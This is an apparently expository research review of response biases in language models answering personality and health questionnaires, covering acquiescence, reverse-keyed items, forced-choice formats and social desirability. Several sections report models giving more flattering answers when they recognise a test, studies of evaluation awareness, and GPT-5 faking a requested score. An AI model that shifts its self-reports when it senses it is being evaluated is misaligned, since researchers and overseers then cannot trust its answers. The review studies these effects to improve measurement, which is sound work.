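The IPIP-NEO-300 is nearly balanced, with 40–60% reverse-keyed items for each trait. Bias would account for less than a fifth of the differences between the models' final scores on that questionnaire, but nearly all of them on most scales with only forward-keyed items. The table also shows why psychologists could use unbalanced questionnaires on people for so long without much harm.

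The sample is another reason for caution. The ten commercial models, which are the ones most people use, are too few for the usual statistical tests. The 46 open-weight models include several sizes from the same families, which may answer in similar ways, so they are not fully independent. The study also covers only the answers models give by default, so it does not show how much bias remains when a prompt assigns the model a character.

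### Agreeing with a reversed item or misreading it

The formula assumes that a model understands the reverse-keyed items. Suppose a model with $\theta = 4$ has no bias but reads every reverse-keyed item as forward-keyed. It answers 4 to both kinds, so the formula puts the trait at 3 and the bias at 1, as it would for a neutral model that agrees with everything. In a group of such models, $F$ and $R$ would also be positively correlated, because both would follow the trait.

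Negation is the obvious cause of such mistakes. *semanticfa* (2026), which describes software for analysing questionnaires without respondents, reports a related problem in text embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Embeddings don't place statements like "I don't talk a lot" opposite their forward-keyed counterparts. A chatbot does more with a sentence than compute an embedding, so this is only weak evidence that chatbots misread reverse-keyed items.

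Words such as "not" explain very little of the result. When Meyer and colleagues recalculated the correlation between $F$ and $R$ on the IPIP-NEO-300 using only reverse-keyed items without a negation, it changed by between −0.03 and +0.08. The pattern also appeared on an impulsivity questionnaire in which only one of 30 items contains an explicit negation.

But a statement can be reversed without containing "not", and some models do seem to misread such items. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tested 47 ordinary language models and 14 "decision models" on 68 items about work and attitudes to change, 13 of them reverse-keyed. Decision models are a new kind of language model that returns a probability for each point of a rating scale and writes no text. Every model answered as each of 100 real Lithuanian employees, from a survey of 263, so the results don't describe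 the models' default answers.

The researchers measured acquiescence as half the sum of $F$ and $R$, as in the formula for $\hat b$. They also compared the models' answers with human answers separately for each kind of item. The table gives the differences from people in standard deviations of the human acquiescence index. A positive number means more agreement than people show.

| Model | Forward-keyed items | Reverse-keyed items | Acquiescence index |
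|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Decide Flash | +3.41 | +3.68 | +3.54 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | −0.85 | +6.20 | +2.68 |
| Median of the 47 ordinary models | −1.20 | +1.40 | +0.21 |

Solar Decide Flash agrees more than people do with both positively keyed and reverse-keyed items, which is the pattern expected from acquiescence. Microsoft-Decision-1 also has a high acquiescence index, but nearly all its extra agreement is on reverse-keyed items. Its average for "I usually resist new ideas" was 3.86, compared with 1.86 for people. It seems to have answered most reverse-keyed items as if they were positively keyed. A single bias score would put both models in the same category, although only Solar Decide Flash tends to agree regardless of keying.

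The ordinary models show neither pattern. They agree less than people with the forward-keyed items and more with the reverse-keyed ones, so the gap between $F$ and $R$ is smaller (1.20 points in the median model versus 2.00 in people). These models also chose the midpoint for 38% of their answers, compared with 21% in people. Midpoint answering, which reverse keying can't correct, explains the smaller gap better than acquiescence does.

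Two results from Meyer and colleagues are evidence against misreading as the explanation for the much larger biases they found. First, each model's bias was fairly stable in size and direction across the scales of the same questionnaire. If a model misread reverse-keyed items, its apparent bias would be $\theta - m$, which should be positive for traits on which the model scores high and negative for traits on which it scores low. Second, the same loss of consistency appears in the choices between gambles, which contain no reversed statements to misread. Misreading is probably specific to particular models, which is a good reason to examine $F$ and $R$ separately for each one.

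### What reversed items cost

Balanced keying is standard advice for personality scales, but it rests on assumptions that are rarely exactly true. *Measuring single constructs by single items*, which describes a very short personality test, calls it improbable that forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items attract acquiescence equally. Acquiescence also probably works differently with and without a negation. If it adds 1 point to a respondent's forward-keyed answers and only 0.5 to reverse-keyed ones, a balanced scale still overstates the trait by 0.25 points, though this is far less than the full point on a forward-keyed scale. A test with one item per trait can't use balanced keying.

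Reverse-keyed items may also measure the trait slightly less well. Human consistency fell somewhat as the proportion of these items rose, which fits earlier evidence that reverse keying modestly reduces validity. This loss may sometimes outweigh the benefit for people, whose bias share is 9–16%, but it almost certainly doesn't for models, whose bias share is above 80%.

Reverse keying also creates a more mundane risk that researchers will score items in the wrong direction. In the first version of an earlier study on the same survey, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared human answers that they had recoded with model answers that they had not. Correcting this moved OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini from first place to tenth in their ranking of how closely models resemble people. On "I usually resist new ideas", people averaged 4.14 after recoding and gpt-5.4-mini averaged 1.97 without it. This made the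 model look very different from people, although its answer was close to their unrecoded average of 1.86. Researchers can catch this mistake by checking a single item with a known answer.

The same study had also measured acquiescence by $F - R$. By the formula, this difference depends only on the trait when answers are unrecoded, so it is zero for a neutral respondent who agrees with everything and large for a respondent who follows the content closely. After the researchers switched to $(F + R)/2$ and used unrecoded answers for both groups, gpt-5.4-mini's excess acquiescence fell from 1.29 standard deviations to 0.21.

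### Correcting acquiescence statistically

Psychologists also remove acquiescence after collecting the answers. The simplest method, centring, subtracts each respondent's average answer from all their answers. It works well if the items are balanced. The calm respondent with a bias of 1 answers 3 to forward-keyed items and 5 to reverse-keyed ones, so the average is 4 and the centred forward-keyed answers are −1, which is the respondent's true distance from the midpoint.

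On an unbalanced scale, centring removes part of the trait along with the bias. If a share $p$ of the items is reverse-keyed, the centred answer to a forward-keyed item is $2p(\theta - m)$, where $\theta - m$ is the respondent's position relative to the midpoint. With a quarter of the items reverse-keyed, a respondent one point below the midpoint appears only half a point below it. With no reverse-keyed items, every respondent gets a centred score of 0.

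In people, centring on suitable items can make a real difference. Without a correction for acquiescence, *SENNA Inventory for the Assessment of Social and Emotional Skills* could not recover one of the skill areas the questionnaire was meant to measure. Many reverse-keyed items grouped on a factor that seemed to reflect acquiescence.

A more elaborate method adds a random-intercept factor to the statistical model. This factor affects every item equally and is unrelated to the trait, so it captures each respondent's tendency to answer high or low. *Psychometric re-evaluation of the locus of control short scale (IE-4)*, which applies the method to a German questionnaire about control over one's life, stresses that it makes sense only with reverse-keyed items. If all items are keyed in the same direction, a high trait level and a habit of agreeing raise the answers in the same way, and no statistical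 model can separate them.

Even with reverse-keyed items, adding a factor for wording effects may not make a particular respondent's score more accurate. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores*, a systematic evaluation, found no such improvement. The extra factor can still clarify how the items relate to one another. For language models, where the purpose is usually to describe one system or compare a few, the simple average of a balanced scale is probably the better choice.

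In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open-weight models rate words instead of questionnaire statements. The models rated more than 100,000 words on 14 qualities, such as how concrete, exciting or moral each word is. The study split each rating into the models' shared rating of the word, the model's overall tendency to rate high or low, the model's deviation specific to that word, and noise. These word-specific deviations made up 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for association with a gender. A constant bias cannot produce them, because it would affect every word equally. Models therefore differ in more than response bias, even if personality questionnaires mostly fail to capture these differences.

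The method could also be used on questionnaire items, but it has a similar drawback to centring. A model that really judges everything harshly would have a low average on the moral ratings, and the analysis would count this as bias. Unlike an overall average, reverse-keyed items can distinguish general severity from a preference for low numbers.

### Reversing the answer scale instead

Writing good reverse-keyed items is laborious, and reversing the answer scale would be easier. But when Meyer and colleagues reversed the scale for whole questionnaires, the link between keying and consistency remained. A uniform reversal can change the direction of a bias, but the bias still affects every item in the same way.

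They suggest reversing the scale on only half the items, but say this is untested. Whether it would work depends on where the bias comes from. Suppose a model's tendency to agree adds an amount $a$ to its answers, and its tendency to choose high numbers adds an amount $c$. On the usual scale, where 5 means strong agreement, the total bias towards agreement is $a + c$. On a reversed scale, where 5 means strong disagreement, it is $a - c$. If half the items use each scale, the bias towards high numbers cancels, but the bias towards agreement remains. On a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items, the score would be $\theta + a$, where $\theta$ is the score without either bias.

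The mixture probably differs between models. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* asked ten leading models both whether they approved of an action and whether they opposed it, in 1.35 million trials that varied the wording and format independently. The bias was widespread but took a different form in each model, and the largest apparent biases came almost entirely from surface features of the question. Half-reversed scales might work well for models whose bias comes from such features but do little for models that really tend to agree.

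A researcher could measure the two habits separately by using both kinds of item with both scales, converting all the answers to degrees of agreement, and calculating $\hat b$ once for each scale. Half the sum of the two results is the preference for agreement, and half the difference is the preference for high numbers.

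## Do models give more flattering answers when they recognise a personality test?

The best-known evidence that models give more flattering answers when they recognise a personality test comes from *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 and seven other models scored as calmer, kinder and more diligent when a prompt contained many items from a personality test than when it contained only one. The change was large in some models, but it is less certain that recognising the test caused it.

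The researchers had to compare two conditions because reverse-keyed items, which reveal acquiescence, can't reveal flattery.

### Why balanced keying misses flattery

Socially desirable responding adds one more term to the formula for a single answer:

$$\text{answer} = m + k(\theta - m) + b + g\,d + \text{noise}$$

Here $d$ is how far the respondent moves each answer in the flattering direction, and $g$ is +1 if agreeing with the item is flattering and −1 if disagreeing is. On a conscientiousness scale, agreement with a forward-keyed item ("I finish what I start") is flattering and agreement with a reverse-keyed one ("I leave things in a mess") is not, so $g$ is always equal to $k$. The average answers to the two kinds of item are then

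$$F = \theta + d + b \qquad \text{and} \qquad R = 2m - \theta - d + b .$$

The estimate of the trait, $m + (F - R)/2$, is $\theta + d$. The bias towards agreement, $b$, cancels as before, but the shift towards flattering answers, $d$, remains. For neuroticism, flattering answers lower the score, so the estimate is $\theta - d$.

On any balanced scale the score is $\theta + c\,d$, where $c$ is the average of $k \times g$ over the items. Balanced keying makes the average of $k$ zero, but $c$ stays non-zero if $g$ changes sign along with $k$. To make $c$ zero, the flattering answer would have to lower the trait score on half of the items. "I waste hours checking my work" is one such item, because agreeing suggests conscientiousness but isn't flattering. Big Five questionnaires mostly lack this balance. As Salecha and colleagues point out, people prefer a low score on neuroticism and a high one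 on the other four traits.

### From one item to twenty

Their questionnaire had 100 items from the same public pool as the IPIP-NEO-300. They put between one and 20 items in each prompt and started a new conversation for every batch, so the model never saw items from earlier batches. They ran each batch size 30 times, with the same items and answer scale throughout. The table gives GPT-4's average scores.

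| Trait | 1 item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Change in human standard deviations | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 | +0.96 |
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 | +0.77 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 | +0.77 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 | −0.85 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 | +0.73 |

Scores on all five traits moved in the flattering direction, by an average of 0.82 points, or 1.20 human standard deviations. A shift that large would take a person from the middle of the population to roughly the top eighth.

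The other models shifted less. For these comparisons the researchers used ten items per prompt instead of 20, which lowers GPT-4's figure slightly.

| Model | Shift from 1 to 10 items (points) | Shift in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
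| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.12 | 0.18 |

Salecha and colleagues conclude that larger and more recent models are more biased. This pattern holds between the two Claude 3 models and from Llama 2 to Llama 3, but Claude 3 Haiku shifted less than text-davinci-002, the oldest OpenAI model in the set.

The shift stayed about the same size when the researchers paraphrased the items by hand, so word-for-word memory of the test is an unlikely cause. It also changed little in size when they shuffled the items, either within each trait or across the whole questionnaire, and when they varied the temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's replies are) from 0 to 1.2.

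When the researchers reverse-keyed every item by adding negations, GPT-4's shift fell from 0.81 points to 0.38. When they made every item forward-keyed, it was 0.76, close to the original. They correctly infer that acquiescence can't fully explain the shift, and the three figures suggest that it doesn't explain the drop to 0.38 either. If seeing more items had made GPT-4 more inclined to agree, the original questionnaire, which mixes both kinds of item, should have produced a shift between those of the two rewritten versions. Its shift was at least as large as either. The negations are a likelier cause, perhaps because GPT-4 gave milder or more confused answers to negated statements. If so, the smaller shift doesn't mean the reversed questionnaire is more accurate.

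### Recognition or clearer reading?

Salecha and colleagues attribute the shift towards flattering answers to models recognising the test. When shown five randomly chosen items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. The models that recognised the test most often also tended to shift most, but only a handful were compared. The recognition test also shows only that models can identify the survey when asked, not whether that knowledge affects their answers when nobody asks.

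Salecha and colleagues didn't test another explanation that fits GPT-4's average scores. With one item per prompt, all five scores were between 2.87 and 3.64. A respondent who repeated one answer regardless of content would also score about 3 on a balanced scale. GPT-4 may have answered single items partly in this way, since "I worry about things" is an odd statement to give a chatbot with no context. More items would make the expected kind of answer clearer, and the scores would move away from 3 as the answers came to depend on the content. For a chatbot trained to be patient and careful, those answers would look flattering even if it hadn't recognised a personality test.

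The scores are some evidence against this. If clearer reading stretched every answer away from the midpoint by the same factor, each trait's distance from 3 would grow in proportion. The distance roughly doubled for agreeableness, from 0.64 to 1.41, but grew almost fivefold for conscientiousness, from 0.25 to 1.20. Extraversion started at 3.00, so stretching could not have moved it, yet it ended at 3.74. The changes in points are much more even, from 0.73 to 0.96, which looks more like a fixed flattering amount added to every trait. But a chatbot might find single items about parties harder to interpret than single items about kindness. The factor would then differ between traits, and stretching could still explain the scores.

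Comparing the average answer to each item before recoding, with one item in the prompt and with twenty, would settle most of this. For example, GPT-4's single-item score for conscientiousness was 3.25. If GPT-4 was following the content, the forward-keyed items would average 3.25 and the reverse-keyed ones 2.75. If it was agreeing with nearly everything, the averages could be 4.25 and 3.75, which produce the same score. Items on which the single answer leaned in the unflattering direction would be even more informative. If GPT-4 averaged 3.4 on "I worry about things" when it saw that item alone, then with twenty items in the prompt, clearer reading should raise the average towards 4, whereas flattery should lower it below 3. Salecha and colleagues published their conversations with the models, so anyone could calculate these averages.

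The paper's best evidence for recognition comes from a condition in which GPT-4 saw a single item and the prompt stated that it came from a Big Five personality survey. The scores moved in the flattering direction about as far as with five unlabelled items, which is hard to explain if the model needed other items to understand the question. However, the label indicates both that the model is taking a test and what sort of reply the item calls for. A prompt that asked the model to describe its usual manner, without mentioning a survey, could separate these two effects because it would give a similar hint about the reply.

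Recognition probably doesn't explain the whole shift either. GPT-4 recognised the survey almost every time from five items, but its scores moved by roughly another tenth of a point between 10 and 20 items.

*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a more direct way to test the effects of recognition. The researchers altered models' internal activity to strengthen or suppress signs of evaluation awareness, which are hints in the output that the model recognises it is being tested. The effect on how models handled harmful requests differed between models. Using the same intervention during a personality questionnaire would change recognition without changing the prompt.

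### The same comparison on health questionnaires

*Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) applied a similar design to four questionnaires that doctors use to screen for anxiety, depression, hazardous drinking and an unhealthy lifestyle. In April 2025, four OpenAI models answered as "a random member of the public", first with each item in a separate conversation and then with the whole questionnaire in one prompt. Each figure is an average of 100 runs, with the separate-item result before the arrow and the full-questionnaire result after it.

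| Questionnaire | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (0–21) | 15.8 → 7.7 | 13.0 → 7.6 | 14.1 → 8.5 | 13.3 → 10.1 | about 3 |
| Depression (0–27) | 17.5 → 5.6 | 13.5 → 7.3 | 14.6 → 8.7 | 13.5 → 11.2 | about 3 |
| Alcohol (0–40) | 2.5 → 5.2 | 3.0 → 2.7 | 13.1 → 10.3 | 11.7 → 7.2 | 3.8 |
| Healthy lifestyle (0–100) | 61.6 → 75.2 | 64.4 → 72.6 | 60.9 → 72.8 | 59.6 → 70.8 | 73.9 |

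Fourteen of the 16 shifts were in the flattering direction and statistically significant. The two exceptions both concern alcohol. GPT-4o's answers barely changed, and GPT-4o mini reported more drinking when it was given the whole questionnaire.

Clearer reading is a much weaker explanation for these results than for GPT-4's personality scores. All four models began above the midpoint of the anxiety scale (10.5) and ended below it, and stretching an answer away from the midpoint can't move it to the other side. O'Malley also considers whether the models simply chose middle answers when an item came alone, but rejects this because of the alcohol results. He says the two o1 models answered well above the midpoint there, but a total of 12 or 13 out of 40 is below it, at about 1.2 to 1.3 per item on a scale from 0 to 4. His conclusion still stands, because the GPT-4o models scored near the bottom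 of the same scale.

But these models were instructed to imitate an ordinary person, and most people aren't severely anxious or depressed. All 14 significant shifts brought the score closer to the published average for people. A model that saw the whole questionnaire may have recognised it as a screening test on which most people score low, which would make its answers more accurate as well as more flattering. O'Malley gives the human averages only as a rough guide, because the people in those samples may differ from the population the model was imitating. Even so, a questionnaire on which the typical person looks bad would be a better test, because an accurate imitation would then require unflattering answers.

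The shifts also varied too much between models and scales for a single correction to work. On depression, GPT-4o mini shifted by 3.4 human standard deviations and o1 by 0.7. On alcohol, o1 had the largest flattering shift, while GPT-4o mini shifted in the unflattering direction. O'Malley notes that all four models are now out of date and come from one company, and calls for repeating the study on current models from other developers.

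### What newer models know about the tests

Newer models can identify which trait a questionnaire item measures, which they would need to do to give a flattering answer. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on four questionnaires about personality, values, moral views and dark traits. The models were given an item and a list of the traits that the questionnaire measures, and picked the right trait with an average F1 score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect accuracy. Guessing would give 0.2 on the Big Five Inventory.

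The models also had to state how many points each answer earns, so they needed to know which items are reverse-keyed. GPT-5 was off by 0.01 points on average and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 0.16, compared with about 1.6 for guessing on a five-point scale. When told to get a particular score, GPT-5 came within 0.1 points of it, so it can fake a result on instruction.

Han and colleagues take all this as evidence of contamination, meaning that the questionnaires were in the models' training data, and some of it is. GPT-5 correctly filled in the missing keyword of an item 79% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 64% of the time, which is hard to do without having seen the items. But the average model managed only 39%, and when the models had to produce an item from just its number and the questionnaire's name, their attempts were on average no closer to the original than a plain definition of the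 trait. Anyone who understands English can tell that "I worry about things" is about neuroticism and that calm is more attractive than worry. A new questionnaire with unfamiliar wording would therefore not prevent flattery, as the paraphrased items in Salecha and colleagues' study also suggest.

Models also recognise personality tests other than questionnaires. *GenPT* (2026) reports strong signs that models which accept images have seen the pictures from classic projective tests, in which a person tells a story about an ambiguous scene.

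Han and colleagues tested what the models could do on request. They did not compare the models' ordinary answers when the test was easier or harder to recognise, so the results don't show that newer models use those abilities when they answer normally.

### Public and anonymous answers

Psychologists often test whether people give flattering answers by changing who will see the answers. If respondents admit to more faults anonymously than under their own names, at least some of the difference is self-presentation. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), which tested 20 models for 30 biases, included a version of this method. The test used 16 statements from the Marlowe–Crowne scale, a 1960 questionnaire designed to catch people who claim to be implausibly good, and presented the statements with either a public or an anonymous framing.

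On their index, which runs from −1 to 1 with 0 for no effect, GPT-4o scored 0.09. In the simplest form of the index, that score would correspond to the difference between answers of 4.4 and 4.0. By comparison, GPT-4o scored 0.60 for anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an arbitrary number mentioned in the question.

The small effect of an audience is consistent with the large effect of seeing more items. A model may give flattering answers to any statement that looks like part of a personality test, whoever is supposed to be reading. Both framings used statements from a famous test, so GPT-4o could have given equally flattering answers in both. A promise of anonymity may also have little effect on a chatbot, since its replies always go to whoever is running it.

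Another approach is to include a lie scale, a set of items on which an improbably virtuous pattern of answers counts as evidence of flattery. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models a short Eysenck questionnaire that includes a six-item lie scale. Lie-scale items are usually about small faults that nearly everyone has, such as having cheated at a game. A person who denies all of them is probably lying, but a chatbot that denies ever having cheated at cards may well be telling the truth. A high lie score is therefore weak evidence of flattery when a model answers as itself. It is stronger evidence when the model plays a human character, who would normally have such faults.

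### Flattery or a trained disposition?

According to Neuroscience News' *AI Tweaks Personality Tests to Appear More Likable*, Salecha and colleagues think the shift probably comes from the final stage of training, in which people choose the replies they prefer. That is plausible, but the same training also changes how a model treats its users. If people prefer patient and friendly replies, the model may become more agreeable in every conversation, and an accurate questionnaire should record that change.

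In the formula, a real change in disposition raises $\theta$ and flattery raises $d$, but the score depends only on their sum. GPT-4's agreeableness score of 4.41 could come from a true position of 4.41 with no flattery, or from a true position of 3.64 plus 0.77 points of flattery. The second reading assumes that the single-item score is the true position, which the experiment does not establish. The shift of 0.82 points measures how much the answers depend on the prompt. It would measure flattery only if GPT-4 had answered single items accurately and without flattery.

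The profiles of newer models fit a trained disposition slightly better than a general tendency to choose flattering answers. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports average scores from 20 runs of the Big Five Inventory for three OpenAI models, alongside published human averages. GPT-5 scored 1.6 human standard deviations above the human average on conscientiousness, about 1.1 above on openness and 0.8 above on agreeableness, and 1.1 below on neuroticism. But its extraversion score was 3.10, slightly below the human average of 3.18, while GPT-3.5 scored 3.78. A general tendency to choose flattering answers should have raised extraversion too, as it apparently did in GPT-4 when the prompt held 20 items. One might expect developers to produce a careful, even-tempered assistant that isn't especially outgoing. However, a model that chose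 answers that make an assistant look good might have the same profile, so this result may not distinguish the two explanations either.

The obvious way to tell whether a model's answers are flattering is to look at evidence from outside the questionnaire. Brennan and Cheong (2026), in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, propose observing what a model does across a standard set of situations, giving the same model a personality questionnaire, and reporting the gap between the two. A conscientiousness score of 4.2 would look like a disposition if the model also checked its work and finished long tasks, and like flattery if it didn't. In Contreras's comparison, models' scores had almost no relation to people's ratings of their output, which gives some reason to doubt that high scores reflect behaviour. But a weak correlation across models could have other causes, including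 a flattering shift of about the same size in every model that leaves little real variation to detect.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) had nine models answer as invented characters whose trait levels were specified in the prompt. They found large shifts towards flattering answers on ordinary rating scales. A score more flattering than the specified level can't be an accurate report of the character. However, these results may reveal little about how much a model flatters itself when it isn't playing a character.

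## Does forced choice between equally desirable statements reduce flattering answers?

Forced choice is meant to remove the flattery that reverse-keyed items don't remove. The respondent reads two or more equally desirable statements and says which fits better, so it can't claim every virtue and no choice is more flattering than another.

The statements "Am concerned about others" and "Carry out my plans" both have a desirability rating of 8.87 on a scale from 1 to 9, but the first measures agreeableness and the second conscientiousness. On a Likert scale, a model can strongly agree with both. If it has to choose the one that describes it better, neither choice is more flattering, so the answer should depend on the traits. The statements must match in desirability because a respondent trying to look good could easily choose between "Am concerned about others" and "Cut others to pieces".

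The pair comes from a questionnaire by Okada and colleagues, who ran the most direct test of this idea on language models. Other forced-choice tests use larger blocks of statements. According to *A Forced-Choice Neural Cognitive Diagnostic Model of Personality Testing* (2025), respondents may pick the statement that fits them best, rank the whole block, or pick the statements that fit them most and least.

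### Why counting choices only ranks traits

The simplest way to score a forced-choice test is to give a trait one point each time the respondent chooses its statement. Suppose one respondent has an agreeableness of 5 and a conscientiousness of 4, and another has 2 and 1. Both will tend to choose the agreeableness statement, so they get similar counts, although the first respondent is much higher on both traits. The counts show which trait is stronger within each respondent, but not which respondent is higher on a given trait.

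Psychologists call such scores ipsative. Scores from thirty pairs always add up to thirty points, so a respondent who gains points on one trait must lose them on another. This also distorts the correlations between traits. If five traits have equal variance and a fixed total, their average correlation must be −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25. In people, the average correlation is about +0.31 once neuroticism is reversed, according to the figures Okada and colleagues use.

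### Estimating traits from differences in utility

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate a trait from the probability of each answer. The Thurstonian version, which builds on the psychologist Louis Thurstone's work on comparative judgments, gives each statement a latent utility, its unobserved appeal to the respondent as a description. *Measuring Negotiation Traits with Collaborative Choice Data* (2026) explains that this utility depends on the respondent's traits and the statement's properties.

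In the model that Okada and colleagues fit, the utility of statement $j$ is

$$\mu_j = a_j \, \theta_{t(j)} ,$$

where $\theta_{t(j)}$ is the respondent's level on the trait that the statement measures and $a_j$ is how strongly the statement reflects that trait. The value of $a_j$ is negative for a reverse-keyed statement. Respondents compare a left and a right statement on a scale from 1 (the left one is much more accurate) to 7 (the right one is much more accurate), with 4 for "about the same". The answer $Y$ depends on the difference between the two utilities:

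$$\eta = \frac{\mu_R - \mu_L}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr(Y \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\eta - \kappa_k)}} , \quad k = 2, \dots, 7 .$$

Each threshold $\kappa_k$ is the difference at which an answer of $k$ or higher becomes as likely as a lower one. The thresholds vary from pair to pair. Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ keeps the difference on roughly the same scale as a single statement.

This model can recover a respondent's overall level if the statements differ in strength. Let $a_L = 0.5$ and $a_R = 1$. A respondent with 0 on both traits has $\eta = 0$, while one with 1 on both has $\eta = 0.5/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.35$ and slightly favors the right statement. Over many pairs, these small differences can separate two respondents whose traits have the same ranking. If both strengths were 1, $\eta$ would be 0 for both respondents and the pair could not distinguish them.

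### Building the thirty pairs

Okada and colleagues started with 100 public Big Five statements. They asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate how desirable the characteristic described in each statement is for an adult, from 1 (very undesirable) to 9 (very desirable). Each model rated every statement 30 times in random order, and a statement's desirability score is the average of its 60 ratings. The two models' averages correlated at 0.993. To compare the models with people, the researchers also had both models rate 100 adjectives that people had already rated. Each model's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.95.

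The researchers dropped two statements about voting and had an optimisation program choose 30 pairs from the remaining 98. Each pair had to combine two different traits, and each of the ten possible combinations had to appear three times. Within these limits, the program made the largest gap in desirability as small as possible and then minimised the total squared gap. The largest gap was 0.18 points and the average was 0.03. These are five of the pairs:

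| First statement | Rating | Second statement | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect others (agreeableness) | 9.00 | Remain calm under pressure (neuroticism, reverse-keyed) | 9.00 |
| Treat all people equally (agreeableness) | 9.00 | Complete tasks successfully (conscientiousness) | 9.00 |
| Don't talk a lot (extraversion, reverse-keyed) | 4.98 | Believe that too much tax money goes to support artists (openness, reverse-keyed) | 4.90 |
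| Worry about things (neuroticism) | 2.70 | Have difficulty understanding abstract ideas (openness, reverse-keyed) | 2.63 |
| Cut others to pieces (agreeableness, reverse-keyed) | 1.00 | Dislike myself (neuroticism) | 1.02 |

### Honest and fake-good instructions

The respondents were 50 invented people with known Big Five levels, drawn at random so that the traits correlated as they do in humans. In December 2025, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answered as each persona. They worked from a short description of the persona that used adjectives with qualifiers such as "a bit" or "extremely".

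Each persona rated the 60 statements one at a time on a seven-point Likert scale and compared them in the 30 pairs. It did both under an honest instruction to present itself as it really is and under a fake-good instruction to make the best possible impression. Psychologists have long used this contrast to study faking in people, because only the instruction changes.

For each model and trait, the researchers subtracted the honest score from the fake-good score for every persona. They then calculated

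$$\tilde d = g \, \frac{\text{mean of the changes}}{\text{standard deviation of the changes}} ,$$

with $g = -1$ for neuroticism and $+1$ for the other traits, so that a positive value always means a flattering shift. Both formats used item response models, which puts a similar scoring method behind each.

All 45 combinations of model and trait shifted in the flattering direction on the Likert form, and the shifts were consistently large. They were much smaller on the matched form, often close to zero. The models with the largest Likert shifts also had the largest reductions, although a few still shifted noticeably on the matched form.

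A large $\tilde d$ doesn't necessarily mean a large change in the trait. If every persona's score rises by about half a unit and the changes have a standard deviation of 0.25, $\tilde d$ is 2. The values therefore can't be compared with the shift of 1.20 human standard deviations that Salecha and colleagues found when GPT-4 saw more of a questionnaire. Values close to zero are also imprecise, since with 50 personas their 95% intervals extend about 0.28 in either direction.

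The two forms contained the same statements, but the Likert form yielded 60 answers and the paired form only 30. Fewer answers make the scores noisier, which increases the standard deviation of the changes and lowers $\tilde d$. But doubling the noise variance would lower $\tilde d$ by at most 29%, which is much too small a drop to explain why the effects were consistently large on the Likert form and often close to zero on the paired form.

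The paired form was usually worse than the Likert form at recovering the personas' known traits. Okada and colleagues measured recovery as the correlation between specified and estimated traits, and they call it acceptable from 0.50 and strong from 0.70. Most models stayed above 0.50 on the pairs. A correlation of 0.50 is a weak standard for describing a single respondent, because the score accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the trait. The Likert form's extra answers may explain part of its advantage.

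### Matching also hides real differences

Matching the statements on desirability probably causes another part of the loss. Of the 30 pairs, 12 combine a forward-keyed statement with a reverse-keyed one, which would normally help to recover a respondent's overall level. But all 12 involve neuroticism, the only trait on which a low score is desirable. If neuroticism is rescored as calmness, every pair contains either two good qualities or two bad ones.

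Suppose that flattery raises all five traits, with neuroticism rescored, by the same amount $d$. The difference that determines the answer then changes by

$$\frac{(a_R - a_L)\,d}{\sqrt{2}} ,$$

which is zero when the two statements are equally strong. This is how the matched form resists flattery. However, a real difference of $d$ on all five traits cancels in exactly the same way. A model that really is kinder, calmer, more diligent, more curious and more outgoing than another could get almost the same scores.

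In the correlations used to create the personas, differences in a persona's average level across the five traits account for about 45% of the variance in those traits. If the pairs perfectly recovered how far each trait lies above or below a persona's own average, but nothing about that average, the scores would correlate with the true traits at about 0.74. Statements of unequal strength can recover some of the missing information, so the correlation can exceed 0.74. Adding more matched pairs of equal strength would not raise it above that level. Pairing a desirable statement with an undesirable one would, but it would also allow a flattering choice again.

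The small shifts are still informative. A model biased towards flattering answers could have consistently favoured diligence over kindness, or calm over imagination. The matched form would have revealed such a preference, but in many cases there was little or none.

The average shift can also miss a complete loss of the persona. Suppose that, under the fake-good instruction, a model answered "about the same" to every pair. Some personas' scores would rise and others would fall, and since the personas are average overall, the mean change would be close to zero. Measuring how well the known traits are recovered under fake-good instructions would reveal this problem, but when Okada and colleagues plot recovery against the size of the shift, they use recovery under honest instructions.

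### Desirable to whom?

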